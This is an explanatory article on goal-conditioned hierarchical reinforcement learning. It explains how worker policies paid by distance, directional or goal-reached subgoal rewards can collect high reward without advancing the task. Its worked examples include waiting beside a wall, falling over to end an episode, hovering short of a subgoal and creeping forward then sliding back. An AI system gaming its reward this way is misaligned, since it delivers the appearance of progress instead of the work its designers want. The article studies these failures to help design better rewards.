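# How workers satisfy distance-based and directional subgoal rewards without serving the task

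## Managers, workers and the three common worker rewards

Goal-conditioned hierarchical reinforcement learning trains robots and software agents using two learned policies. The upper policy, the manager, sets intermediate targets called subgoals. The lower policy, the worker, takes the actions and earns reward for reaching those subgoals, while the manager earns reward when the whole task goes well. The two rewards usually rise together, but a worker can earn nearly all the reward available to it while the task makes no progress.

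Reinforcement learning, with or without a hierarchy, works by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment answers with a new state and a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, a discounted sum of all later rewards, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, their survey of hierarchical methods, write as

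$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t} R_{i+1}$$

Here $R_{i+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $i$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps later has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one.

Suppose a wheeled robot has to dock at a charger in the next room. The task reward, which the environment gives for doing the actual job, is 1 on docking and 0 at every other step. Reaching the charger takes hundreds of small wheel commands, so a robot driving at random will almost never dock, and until it docks once it has nothing to learn from. A manager can divide the problem by first sending the robot to the doorway between the rooms, a common example of a subgoal in this literature. Klissarov and colleagues describe a family of methods that search for such bottlenecks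 and then give a policy a reward of 1 for standing in the doorway and 0 anywhere else. The robot can learn to reach the doorway long before it first finds the charger.

### Who learns from which reward

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduces HIRO, a system for simulated four-legged robots that clearly divides the work between a manager and a worker. Every $c$ steps, where $c$ is the goal interval, the manager receives the state and issues a subgoal. At every step, the worker receives the state and the current subgoal and outputs an action. The environment gives task reward throughout.

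The manager and the worker store different records for training. The manager's record holds the state at the start of the interval, the subgoal, the task rewards over the $c$ steps and the state at the end. The worker's record holds the state, the subgoal, the action, the next state and a worker reward, which a fixed formula computes from the subgoal and the states. Papers usually call this the intrinsic reward. The worker's record contains no task reward. HIRO uses a discount factor of 0.99 for both levels.

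The manager and worker learn at the same time, so the manager's records of what its subgoals achieve go out of date. Early in training, the subgoal "go to the doorway" may end with the robot against a wall, but a few thousand attempts later the same subgoal gets it to the doorway. HIRO corrects the old records by replacing each subgoal with whichever of ten candidates would best explain the recorded actions if the current worker had taken them. The manager then learns what its subgoals achieve with the current worker.

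Some later designs also add an intrinsic term to the manager's task reward, including *S3* (2026) and *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025). In the 2025 paper, this term favours subgoals that are not too hard to reach from the current state.

### Reward hiding

The idea of withholding the task reward from the worker is much older than deep learning. Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993) modelled a learning system on a feudal fief, in which managers command sub-managers and have complete power to reward and punish them. One of its two governing principles, reward hiding, is that a manager must reward a sub-manager for doing as it was told, whether or not this satisfies the commands the manager received from above.

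Under Dayan and Hinton's rule, a sub-manager that misses its subgoal gets no reward, even if its actions happen to satisfy the manager's own goal. It does get the reward for achieving the subgoal, even if that doesn't help the manager. In the doorway example, a robot that reaches the charger by accident without passing through the doorway earns no worker reward. Driving to the doorway earns full worker reward, even when the charger was behind the robot all along.

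Reward hiding was meant to let workers learn even when their manager gives bad orders. At the start of training, many of the manager's orders are mistakes. If the worker's reward depended on the outcome of those orders, it would learn nothing from carrying them out well. With reward hiding, it learns to reach places on demand, so low levels can become competent before the system has reached the top-level goal even once. A second principle, information hiding, means that a sub-manager isn't told what task its manager was given. For example, the level that controls the robot's wheels has no information about the charger.

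Dayan and Hinton tried this on a maze, dividing the grid into quarters and then dividing each quarter again. Their feudal learner began more slowly than an ordinary one-level learner but later found the goal much faster. The pattern was similar when they moved the goal, since the low levels could still navigate the maze. The comparison supports the architecture as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of reward hiding, because the two learners differed in far more than how rewards were assigned. Dayan and Hinton also warned that they had put little effort into tuning.

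Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that each sub-manager has to learn every subtask its manager might set, appropriate or not, which can be very inefficient. They also acknowledged that a sub-manager that knew the higher purpose could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. They accepted this loss because a worker that knew everything would face a problem as large as the original one.

Many modern systems follow the rule strictly. Fu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *MGHRL*, state that success or failure at the task does not affect the reward their low-level policy receives. There is some evidence that this separation improves performance. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies*, found that several workers rewarded for achieving their manager's subgoals did substantially better than cooperating agents that shared one reward, provided that the manager has an adequate set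 of subgoals to choose from. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), a proposal for mixed teams of people and AI agents, uses the same structure and warns that a worker agent rewarded for finishing its assigned tasks might put them ahead of the overall objective.

### Paying for closeness

Under reward hiding, the worker earns reward for following the manager's instructions, but the principle doesn't specify how to measure this. Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals*, group existing systems by their reward formula: some reward the worker for being close to the subgoal, some reward it for moving in a given direction, and some penalise every action that does not immediately achieve the subgoal.

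HIRO pays for closeness. Its distance reward is

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

where $s_t$ is the state before the action, $s_{t+1}$ the state after it, and $g_t$ the subgoal. HIRO's manager states the subgoal as a desired change, so the target is $s_t + g_t$. The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for ordinary straight-line length. The reward is 0 when the worker lands exactly on the target and falls below 0 with every bit of distance from it.

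A relative subgoal goes stale as soon as the robot moves. "Five metres ahead" means a different place after one metre of driving. HIRO therefore updates the subgoal at each step within the interval by the rule

$$g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$$

which keeps the absolute target where it was. Take a doorway 5 metres ahead of a robot at position 0, so that $g_t = 5$. The robot advances 1 metre. The new subgoal is $0 + 5 - 1 = 4$, the target is still at $1 + 4 = 5$, and the reward is −4. Four more steps of the same length earn −3, −2, −1 and 0. The updated subgoal and the quantity inside the bars are the same vector, so at each step the worker loses exactly the distance still to go.

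Nachum and colleagues had practical reasons for this choice. Earlier systems measured progress in a latent space, a set of features learned by a neural network, and the reward was meaningless until the network had learned useful features. HIRO uses the robot's raw position readings, so its worker gets a usable signal from the first step, before it can reach any subgoal and before the task reward has provided any guidance. The formula also needs no design work for a new problem. For the four-legged robot, the goal space includes all the position readings for the torso and joints, so a subgoal specifies both a location and a pose.

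Distance rewards are still the usual choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an upper policy that picks subgoals and a lower policy that earns an intrinsic reward computed in a goal space. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues, 2026) applies a distance reward to a search-and-rescue problem. A function extracts the relevant coordinates from the state, and the worker's reward is the negative Euclidean distance between those coordinates and the subgoal. The manager issues a subgoal at fixed intervals and learns from the discounted task reward collected in between, much as HIRO's does. *S3* rewards the worker according to how close it is to the subgoal when the interval ends.

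The space in which distance is measured has changed more than the formula. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) describes the standard worker reward as minus the distance between a representation of the next state and the subgoal. The 2025 work on graph representations gives a good reason to stop using raw coordinates, because two states can be close in raw space but hard to travel between, as when a doorway is just behind a partition. In that work, the goal space is trained so that distance reflects how hard a place is to reach.

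### Paying for direction

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, had dropped the target and kept only the heading. Their system, FuN, plays Atari games and explores 3D mazes from images, so it has no ready list of coordinates to work with. A network turns each image into a latent state $s_t$, and the manager's subgoal $g_t$ is a direction in that latent space, an arrow of length 1. The worker's directional reward is

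$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \frac{m_i^{\top} g_{t-i}}{\lVert m_i\rVert\,\lVert g_{t-i}\rVert}, \qquad m_i = s_t - s_{t-i}$$

The arrow $m_i$ is the net movement over the last $i$ steps, and $g_{t-i}$ is the direction the manager asked for $i$ steps ago. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two arrows, which is their dot product $m_i^{\top} g_{t-i}$ divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. FuN averages this similarity over the last $c$ steps, with $c = 10$ in the experiments.

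On the office floor plan, if every recent subgoal pointed at the doorway and the robot drove straight towards it, all ten cosines are 1, and so is the reward. If the robot held a steady course 60 degrees off, the reward is 0.5. The cosine divides by the length of the robot's displacement, so the reward doesn't depend on how far the robot moved.

Unlike HIRO's manager, FuN's manager outputs a new direction at every step. The worker acts on the sum of the most recent directions, so its instructions change smoothly. In FuN, $c$ is the horizon over which a direction should take effect.

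Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred directions because they thought a worker could reliably shift the latent state in a given direction but might not be able to reach an arbitrary latent state. They also hoped directions would be more reusable than absolute locations, since a direction such as "swim up for air" makes sense from many positions in a game. The directional reward also fits the manager's learning rule, which turns the subgoal towards the direction the agent actually moved over the next $c$ steps when the return beats the manager's estimate, and away from it when the return falls short. This rule makes sense only if the worker tends to move in the direction the manager sets, and the worker reward is meant to ensure that it does.

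FuN is a partial exception to reward hiding because it includes the task reward in the worker's reward. It trains the worker on the weighted sum $R_t + \alpha R^I_t$, where $R_t$ is the return from the task, $R^I_t$ is the return from following directions and $\alpha$ is a weight that the designer sets. The FuN paper describes this as a softer approach than Dayan and Hinton's.

Papers still compared their methods with FuN in 2025. *HERAKLES* (2025) re-implements it with a horizon of 10 and a weight of 0.5, and *Harnessing the Power of LLMs, Informers and Decision Transformers* (2025) uses it as a baseline for managing mobile networks. Newer systems tend to change the formula. *MRS* (2025) compares the worker's state directly with a goal state and divides by the square of the larger length, so the measure depends on length as well as direction.

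*When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) applies directional subgoals outside robotics, in a model that solves grid puzzles by updating hidden states. A slow module sets a direction, and a fast module incurs a training penalty of 1 minus the cosine between that direction and its own net movement. Chadha chose directions because a fixed target would be brittle while the model's internal states keep shifting. Changing the direction at every step left the model slightly worse off than having no subgoals (a loss of 1.674 against 1.640, lower being better), while holding it for three steps brought the loss down to 1.544, or 1.595 on average over five runs. The penalty helped only at a low weight, around 0.05; at 0.20 and above, the model did worse than without subgoals. These are losses on training data from one small model, so they are weak evidence about robots, but they do show that rewarding a worker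 too heavily for following directions can hurt task performance.

### Paying for arrival

Hierarchical Actor-Critic, or HAC, which Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, introduced, gives no credit for getting warmer. Its goal-reached reward is

$$r(s', g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s' \text{ counts as reaching } g \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

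where $s'$ is the state after the action and $g$ the subgoal. In continuous space a robot never hits a point exactly, so the designer needs a tolerance, a distance within which the subgoal counts as reached. Gürtler and colleagues write this into the formula as a test that comes out as 1 only when $s'$ is sufficiently close to $g$. Levy and colleagues set their tolerances by hand.

A HAC subgoal ends when the worker reaches it or has used $H$ attempts. The limit $H$ was 10 for the three-level simulated robots and generally between 20 and 30 for the two-level ones. If our robot reaches the doorway on its twelfth action, it receives −1 eleven times and then 0, for a total of −11 before discounting. If it fails within a limit of 20, it receives a total of −20, whether it stopped just outside the tolerance or never left its corner.

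This reward is appealing because it encourages only the shortest path. Levy and colleagues wanted short paths because agents learn them more quickly. They gave a further reason for using the same kind of reward at the levels above the worker. HAC trains each manager as though the worker below it were already perfect. Nobody knows what route a perfect worker would have taken, so the manager's reward must not depend on the route.

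A worker learns very little from a reward that is nearly always −1, so HAC uses hindsight. After each attempt, it stores extra copies of the experience in which it replaces the worker's goal with a state the worker reached. A robot that heads for the doorway but ends up at the filing cabinet learns how to get to the filing cabinet. Every attempt therefore yields at least one example of success.

Fu and colleagues used the same rewards of 0 and −1 for a robot arm, with a threshold on the distance between gripper and subgoal. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of learning from demonstrations, also describes the worker in these hierarchies, the low-level policy, as getting its feedback when the agent reaches the specified state.

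### Three reasons the robot never docks

If the robot still fails to reach the charger after training, the simplest explanation is that the worker misses its subgoals. For example, it may head for the doorway, catch on the frame and run out of steps. Under a distance or goal-reached reward, this failure is visible in the worker's own metrics, and the remedy is to improve the worker.

A worker can also earn full reward without helping the task because the manager chose a poor subgoal. The manager may send the robot to a broom cupboard, for example, and the worker may get there promptly. Reward hiding allows this by design and leaves the manager to correct it. The subgoal may also be out of reach, so a low worker reward does not by itself show that the worker is at fault. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists impossible subgoals among the practical difficulties of the method, and Levy and colleagues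 produced them deliberately by removing HAC's subgoal tests. HAC normally tests some of its subgoals by making the worker try to reach them without exploratory noise, and the manager receives a penalty of $-H$ if the worker misses. Without these tests, the managers always learned to set subgoals that the level below could not reach within $H$ actions.

In the remaining case, both levels look competent. The doorway is the right place to go and the robot gets there, but the way it gets there spoils the job. It may have scraped along a glass wall, drained its battery on a needless sprint, or arrived after an automatic door had closed. Gürtler and colleagues give an example in which a manager finds a series of tennis racket positions that happens to meet the ball at the right moment. The worker then learns to reach those positions faster because its reward encourages speed. This counts as an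 improvement under the worker's reward, but the racket is now in place too early and misses the ball.

A subgoal is bad if no way of meeting it would have served the task, as with the broom cupboard. With the doorway and the racket, another way of meeting the same subgoal would have served the task, so the problem was how the worker met it. This can happen because all three formulas compute the worker's reward only from the subgoal and states in the goal space. Harm to the task that doesn't show up in those states doesn't reduce the reward.

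The manager can correct some of this behavior. HIRO's manager receives the task reward for the whole interval, so if the environment penalizes scraping the walls, the manager will learn that doorway subgoals earn less reward with this worker and may route the robot through the middle of the room. The manager's training therefore matters as much as the worker's. But the manager can only make corrections that its subgoals can express. If the goal space contains only positions, no subgoal can specify moving slowly or arriving after the door opens.

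HAC's manager is in a worse position, since its reward depends only on the state reached and the final goal. Scraping a wall on the way to the doorway would not lower the reward at either level. FuN's worker has the task reward mixed into its own, so the scrape would lower its reward directly, by an amount that depends on $\alpha$.

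## How each reward can be earned without progress: worked calculations

Each worker reward is a fixed formula, so a reader can work out by hand which behaviour earns the most. The small cases below are made up for illustration, and their totals are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments. The totals are undiscounted sums unless a discount factor appears.

### Waiting at the wall

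Suppose a robot stands at (0, 0) and its subgoal is at (1, 0). A wall runs between the two points, and its only gap is at height 4. At each step the robot can stay put or move one unit up, down, left or right. The subgoal is on the way to the charger, and the robot can reach it in nine moves: four up, one right through the gap and four down.

Under the distance reward, each step costs the robot its straight-line distance to the subgoal after the move. The first move takes it to (0, 1), which is $\sqrt{2}$ from the subgoal, and the second takes it to (0, 2), which is $\sqrt{5}$ away. The whole detour costs

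$$\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{5}+\sqrt{10}+\sqrt{17}+4+3+2+1+0 \approx 20.9$$

Standing still incurs a penalty of 1 per step. If the goal interval is 10 steps, the total penalty is 10 for waiting and 20.9 for the detour, so the worker earns more by staying where it is. The detour earns more only when the interval reaches 21 steps, which is more than twice as long as the detour takes to walk.

A higher wall makes this much worse. With the gap at height 10, the detour takes 21 moves and incurs a total penalty of about 111.4, so waiting earns a higher reward for any interval up to 111 steps. The route is a little over twice as long as before, but its penalty is more than five times as large because it also leads further from the subgoal.

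In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, Singh and Makhabel (2026) train a policy to steer a simulated 25-centimetre walking robot through a maze. With a plain distance reward, the policy presses the robot against the nearest wall, so they reward progress along a series of waypoints instead.

The figures above assume that the worker's return stops when the interval does. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues, 2019) defines the worker's objective this way, as a discounted sum over the steps for which one subgoal stays in force. Other systems also count reward from beyond the interval. Director, introduced in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022), changes the subgoal every 8 steps but trains its worker with a critic, a network that estimates how much reward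 will follow from a given state. The critic's estimate includes the reward that would come after the eighth step if the same subgoal stayed in force. HIRO's worker also has a critic, and for each recorded step Nachum and colleagues add to the reward 0.99 times the critic's estimate for the next state, with the same target.

Valuing the future as Director does would change the result at the wall, although Director's own worker reward isn't a distance. With Director's discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever gives a total penalty of $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. The detour gives a discounted penalty of 20.2, with nothing added afterward because the robot can stay on the subgoal. The worker now does better by setting out, even if its 8-step interval will expire before it arrives. To get there, it needs the manager to issue the same subgoal again or one further along the route.

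Looking ahead helps only if the discount factor is high enough for the length of the detour. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted penalty is 10 for waiting forever at the original wall and 14.9 for taking the detour, so waiting is again better. With a factor of 0.99 and the gap at height 10, the penalties are 100 for waiting and 101.4 for the detour. Waiting is still slightly better, even though the worker's return now has no cut-off.

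### Falling over and hovering

At the wall, nothing the worker did could end the attempt early. In many simulations a fall ends the episode, and in some hierarchies reaching the subgoal ends the interval. The worker can then choose how many rewards it collects, and it matters a great deal whether those rewards are positive or negative. If the worker earns a constant $b$ minus its distance $d_t$ at each of $T$ steps, its total is

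$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(b-d_t) = bT-\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t$$

Adding $bT$ does not change which behaviour earns the most reward if $T$ is the same for every behaviour, but if the worker's behaviour affects $T$, a positive $b$ favours longer attempts.

In the earlier case of a doorway 5 unit steps ahead on open ground, with $b = 0$, a robot that walks to the doorway earns a total of −10. If it instead topples over on its first step and the fall ends the episode, it is still 5 units away and earns −5 in total. Falling over at once therefore earns more reward than walking to the subgoal.

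Walking to a subgoal $n$ steps away earns a total reward of $-n(n-1)/2$ and falling earns $-n$, so falling earns more whenever the subgoal is more than 3 steps away. For a subgoal 10 steps away, walking earns $-45$ and falling earns $-10$. A critic that counts rewards beyond the interval doesn't fix this, since a robot earns 0 per step both while standing on its subgoal and after its episode ends. At the wall, such a critic would even make falling look better, because falling earns $-1$, compared with $-20.2$ for the detour and $-100$ for waiting.

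Kreidieh and colleagues dealt with this problem in a task where a simulated two-legged robot dribbles a football to a target. The robot often fell, and each fall ended the episode. They changed the worker's reward to

$$r_t = \lVert g_{\max}-g_{\min}\rVert_2 - \lVert s_t+g_t-s_{t+1}\rVert_2$$

where $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$ hold the highest and lowest values the manager can request for each quantity in the goal space. The first term is their measure of the largest possible distance, so that the reward is always positive and a fall costs the worker all the reward it would have earned later. Their goal space has 14 quantities, and the ranges they list put the offset at about 12.3 per step. A robot 5 units from its target in that space would therefore earn about 7.3 for every step it stayed on its feet. They made the task reward positive in the same environment, also to discourage falling.

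An offset like this is safe as long as reaching the subgoal doesn't end the interval. If it does, the offset creates the opposite problem, because the worker can earn more by stopping short of the subgoal. In the example with the subgoal 5 steps away, suppose the worker earns 10 minus its distance after each step, and the interval lasts at most ten steps. A worker that walks straight to the subgoal earns 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, a total of 40, and then the interval ends. A worker that stops one step short earns 6, 7, 8 and 9, then 9 more on each of the six remaining steps, for a total of 84, more than twice as much.

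If the interval always ran its full ten steps, the robot that arrived would earn 10 on each of the last five steps and finish with 90, more than the hovering robot. An arrival bonus of more than 44 would also fix the problem in this example. Kreidieh and colleagues issue subgoals at fixed intervals, so their worker loses no reward by arriving early. HAC does end a subgoal on arrival, but its reward is −1 per step, so delay lowers the worker's total.

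Hovering is also a risk for agents without a hierarchy. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) trains an agent to travel between places in a city and counts a goal as reached when the agent is within 100 metres of it. From 200 metres to 100 metres away, the agent gets an early reward that rises from zero to the full goal reward. At 150 metres the early reward is half the goal reward, so an agent that could collect it three times would earn more than by finishing. The designers give it only once at each location, and only when the agent is getting closer, to stop the agent from repeatedly collecting early rewards near the goal. They acknowledge that a longer route can still earn slightly more than a short one.

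In *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning*, Marzi, Khehra and Cini (2023) train simulated walking bodies in which each worker controls a joint. The worker's reward is the cosine between its command and its own change of state, plus 1, so it ranges from 0 to 2. They added the 1 so that workers wouldn't get negative rewards early in training, before they had learned to follow commands. The added 1 also rewards staying upright, because episodes last 1,000 steps unless the body crashes. A worker that always moved at right angles to its commands would earn 1 per step, or 1,000 over a full episode. One that followed its commands perfectly would earn 2 per step, but only 800 in total if it crashed at step 400. The real totals would differ, because every level also receives the environment's reward for distance covered.

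In Marzi and colleagues' second task, workers sort the nodes of a network into groups. An episode lasts at most 50 steps and ends as soon as the sorting is correct. A worker earns 0.01 for each step on which it matches its command and loses 0.01 for each step on which it doesn't. An obedient worker that finishes at step 20 gives up as much as 0.30 in later rewards, which on its own would be a reason to delay. But all levels also share an environment reward that includes one point for each unused step, and the 30 points for finishing at step 20 far outweigh the 0.30.

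### Creeping forward and sliding back

FuN's directional reward removes the incentive to wait beside a wall, since a robot that doesn't move has no direction to compare with the subgoal. The reward also doesn't depend on how far the robot moved.

Suppose the subgoal is the direction (1, 0). A robot that moves 0.01 units per step in exactly that direction has a cosine similarity of 1 with the subgoal. A robot that moves (3, 1) per step has a cosine similarity of $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95. On a steady course, every term in FuN's ten-step average is the same, so each robot's reward per step equals its cosine similarity. After 100 steps, the slow robot has earned 100 for advancing 1 unit in the subgoal direction, while the fast one has earned about 95 for advancing 300.

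The manager's learning rule doesn't correct this directly, because it uses the same cosine. Speed affects the training of either level only through the task return, which FuN adds to the worker's directional reward. A worker trained on the directional reward alone would have no incentive to move faster.

Because the reward ignores the length of each step, a single large setback also reduces the total very little. Suppose a robot creeps uphill in the requested direction for 99 steps, slides back to its starting point in one step, and repeats this indefinitely. It makes no net progress.

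FuN compares the robot's current position with each of its last ten positions. On the step when it slides back, all ten comparisons point the wrong way, and the reward is −1. One step later, the robot is ahead of where it landed but still behind the nine positions before that, so the reward is $(1-9)/10 = -0.8$. The reward then rises by 0.2 per step. The ten rewards affected by the slide run from −1 to 0.8 and add up to −1. On the other 90 steps the robot earns 1, so its average over the cycle is

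$$\frac{90-1}{100} = 0.89$$

The worker would earn slightly more by not sliding, so the reward doesn't encourage the slide, but it gives the worker very little reason to avoid it. A robot that took a safe path 30 degrees off the requested direction would earn only 0.87 per step, even though it would make progress.

Averaging over ten steps does prevent the same trick on a short cycle. If the robot creeps forward for nine steps and slides back on the tenth, it is behind its recent positions as often as it is ahead of them, and the comparison with its position ten steps earlier counts as 0 because the two positions are the same. The average reward over the cycle is therefore 0. For a cycle of $n$ steps, where $n$ is at least 11, the average is $1 - 11/n$, which is 0.45 for 20 steps and 0.78 for 50.

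A reward based only on the latest step lacks this protection. Marzi and colleagues compare each command with the change of state over a single step. On the ten-step cycle, their formula would give 2 for each of the nine forward steps and 0 for the slide, an average of 1.8 out of 2.

### Comparing where the worker is with where it should be

Director also uses a cosine, but it compares the worker's current state with a goal state chosen by the manager, rather than comparing directions of movement. Both states are vectors of 1,024 numbers in the latent space of a learned model of the environment. Hafner and colleagues considered using negative distance instead but found that cosine similarity worked better.

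An ordinary cosine divides by the lengths of both vectors, so it compares only their directions from the origin, the point where every feature is zero. Hafner and colleagues warn that this would encourage the worker to stay near the origin, where a small move in the right direction could satisfy any subgoal.

Suppose a worker in a two-dimensional state space is at (10, 0) when the manager requests (0, 10). The requested state is 14.1 units away, but every point on the line from the origin through (0, 10) has a cosine of 1 with the requested state. The worker can therefore earn full reward by stopping at (0, 0.1), which is only 10 units away. If the manager then requests (10, 0), the worker can earn full reward again by moving just 0.14 units to (0.1, 0). It can keep satisfying requests this way, staying near the origin and never coming near a requested state.

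Dropping the lengths from the formula causes the opposite problem. The inner product $g^{\top}s_{t+1}$ keeps growing as the state moves further in the direction of the subgoal, which, as Hafner and colleagues point out, encourages the worker to overshoot. Dividing by the square of the subgoal's length puts different subgoals on the same scale, but the worker still earns more reward by overshooting.

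Director's solution, the max-cosine reward, divides both vectors by whichever length is larger:

$$r_t = \left(\frac{g}{m}\right)^{\top}\left(\frac{s_{t+1}}{m}\right), \qquad m = \max\left(\lVert g\rVert,\lVert s_{t+1}\rVert\right)$$

This is the ordinary cosine multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer one. That ratio is 1 only when the lengths match, so the worker gets the full reward of 1 only in the requested state. *MRS* uses the same measure. The table compares the formulas for a subgoal of (10, 0).

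| Worker's state | Ordinary cosine | Inner product | Inner product divided by squared subgoal length | Max-cosine | Negative distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (0.1, 0), near the origin | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −9.9 |
| (10, 0), the subgoal | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (20, 0), twice as far out | 1 | 200 | 2 | 0.5 | −10 |

Negative distance also peaks at the subgoal, but its scale depends on the latent space. If training stretched every feature by a factor of ten, all the distances would be ten times larger, while the max-cosine rewards would stay the same.

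The repair fixes the length problem, but a worker can still earn nearly full reward with an important detail wrong. Suppose all 1,024 features of the subgoal equal 1, and the worker matches every one except the last, where it has −1. Its reward is $(1023-1)/1024$, or 0.998. If that feature recorded whether a door was open, the worker would earn this reward in front of a closed door. With ten features wrong, it would still earn 0.98. Real latent features aren't this uniform, and a door might affect many of them, so the size of this effect in Director is an open question.

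### Arriving in a way that hurts the task

The goal-reached reward avoids most of these problems. HAC's version gives −1 per step and 0 on arrival, so a robot can't earn anything by hovering or pointing the right way. Waiting at the wall for the full 20-step limit scores −20, while the nine-move detour scores −8. Falling can still score higher than walking if it ends the episode, since a single −1 is better than the −4 for a five-step walk. The reward also doesn't specify how the robot should arrive.

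Suppose a clear route to the doorway takes 12 steps and earns −11, while a route that scrapes along a glass wall takes 11 steps and earns −10. The route along the wall earns a higher reward however much damage the robot does there, as long as the damage doesn't stop the robot from arriving.

When the goal space contains only positions, the reward also doesn't depend on speed on arrival. Suppose a worker drives a robot to a doorway 5 metres away at 1 metre per step. It arrives after five steps and earns −4. If braking to stop there would take two more steps, it would earn −6. The worker therefore earns more by driving through the doorway at full speed, even if there is a desk just beyond the doorway.

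A designer can add speed to the goal space. Kreidieh and colleagues included the body's velocity in their football task, so their manager can set goals that require the robot to arrive slowly. But their goal space covers only the robot's body and feet, not the ball. The robot could match a requested pose exactly while knocking the ball away from the target, and its worker reward would be the same as if it had left the ball alone. A directional or goal-reached reward computed from the same quantities wouldn't depend on the ball either.

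The tolerance hides differences even in quantities that the goal space includes. With a tolerance of half a metre, a robot that stops 40 centimetres short of a doorway counts as having reached it, and so does one that stops in the middle of the doorway and blocks it.

A tolerance that is too large can even bring back the problem at the wall, where the robot starts exactly 1 unit from its subgoal. With a tolerance of 1, the robot counts as having reached the subgoal before it moves, so it gets full reward on the wrong side of the wall. Lowering the tolerance to 0.9 means it has to take the detour.

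### Whether training finds these behaviours

These calculations show which behaviour earns the most, but a learning algorithm doesn't compare every possible behaviour. It starts with a policy and improves it through trial and error, so it may never find a high-reward exploit, and it may also get stuck in a bad behaviour when a better one would earn more.

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) showed how an agent gets stuck. They trained agents without a hierarchy on a reward that was mostly minus the distance to the goal, and they mostly gave it only at the end of an episode. In the wall example, a reward given only at the end would favour the detour if the robot had at least nine steps, because the robot would earn at least 0 for arriving and −1 for waiting. Reaching the goal also earned the most in their tasks. But in a maze with many dead ends, an agent trained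 with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, learned to exploit a corridor at the top in all five runs and never reached the goal.

A simpler task, in which an agent moves along a warped circular track, isolated the cause. With the distance reward, the agent settled at a point that was close to the goal in a straight line but not along the track. When the reward was changed to favour staying away from that point, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. It could have reached the goal before, but it had stayed at that point because every small change to its behaviour lowered its reward.

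In Nachum and colleagues' experiments, the outcome depended heavily on the training method. In their main maze, the robot starts at (0, 0) and has to reach (0, 16), but blocks force it to go through (16, 0) and (16, 16). The task reward is minus the straight-line distance to the target. At the first corner, the robot is 22.6 units from the target, up from 16 at the start, so the manager faces the same kind of trap as the worker at the wall. HIRO still reached the end of the maze in 99 percent of tests. SNN4HRL, an earlier method that trains a set of movement skills and then a manager to choose among them, never reached it with either sparse or dense rewards. Nachum and colleagues report that with dense rewards, SNN4HRL often settled quickly into a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change would improve.

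HIRO's training may have helped it avoid the trap. The targets were spread at random over the whole area, so the robot could practise on nearby ones before it had to round both corners. Trott and colleagues instead drew their goals from one region of the maze.

With HIRO, the robot also avoided falling over, even though the arithmetic suggests that falling might increase the worker's total reward. In a task where the robot collects apples and avoids bombs, the worker's distance reward is never above 0, and a fall ends the episode, so falling early could prevent further negative rewards. Yet the best policies collected an average of about three more apples than bombs over ten trials, which a robot that fell at the start couldn't have done. The four-legged robot may simply be hard to topple. Its subgoals also specify height and joint positions, so a fall could increase the distance for which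 the worker is penalized. Kreidieh and colleagues, whose two-legged robot often fell, thought the problem serious enough to change the reward.

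## What theorems guarantee when every subtask is solved

Even if every worker earned the highest possible reward on every subtask, the whole task could still go worse than necessary, because a subtask's reward can leave out penalties that the task reward includes.

### Leaving by the nearest door

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) defines two kinds of optimality for a hierarchical policy. In the MAXQ method, a programmer divides a task into subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. The combined policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy consistent with the hierarchy earns more task reward. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Each subtask learns from the task reward it collects while it runs, plus a pseudo-reward that the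 programmer attaches to the states where the subtask can end.

Dietterich's example is a maze with two rooms and two doors between them. A robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right one. It can move north, south or east, and each move gives a reward of -1. The first subtask, Exit, ends when the robot leaves the left room by either door. The second ends when it reaches the goal, which is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 moves from the lower one.

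The pseudo-reward is 0 at both exits, so the best policy for Exit is to use the nearer door. Suppose the robot can leave by the lower door in 3 moves or by the upper door in 5. It takes the lower door and then needs 6 more moves, for a total of 9, although by the upper door it would have needed only 5 + 2 = 7. Both subtasks have the best policies, so the result is recursively optimal, but it isn't hierarchically optimal.

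The problem is that Exit's return leaves out every penalty after the door. Reward hiding doesn't cause this, because the penalty for each move is the task reward, and Exit receives it in full for the moves it makes. Giving a worker the task reward therefore doesn't fix the problem if the worker's return stops when its subtask ends.

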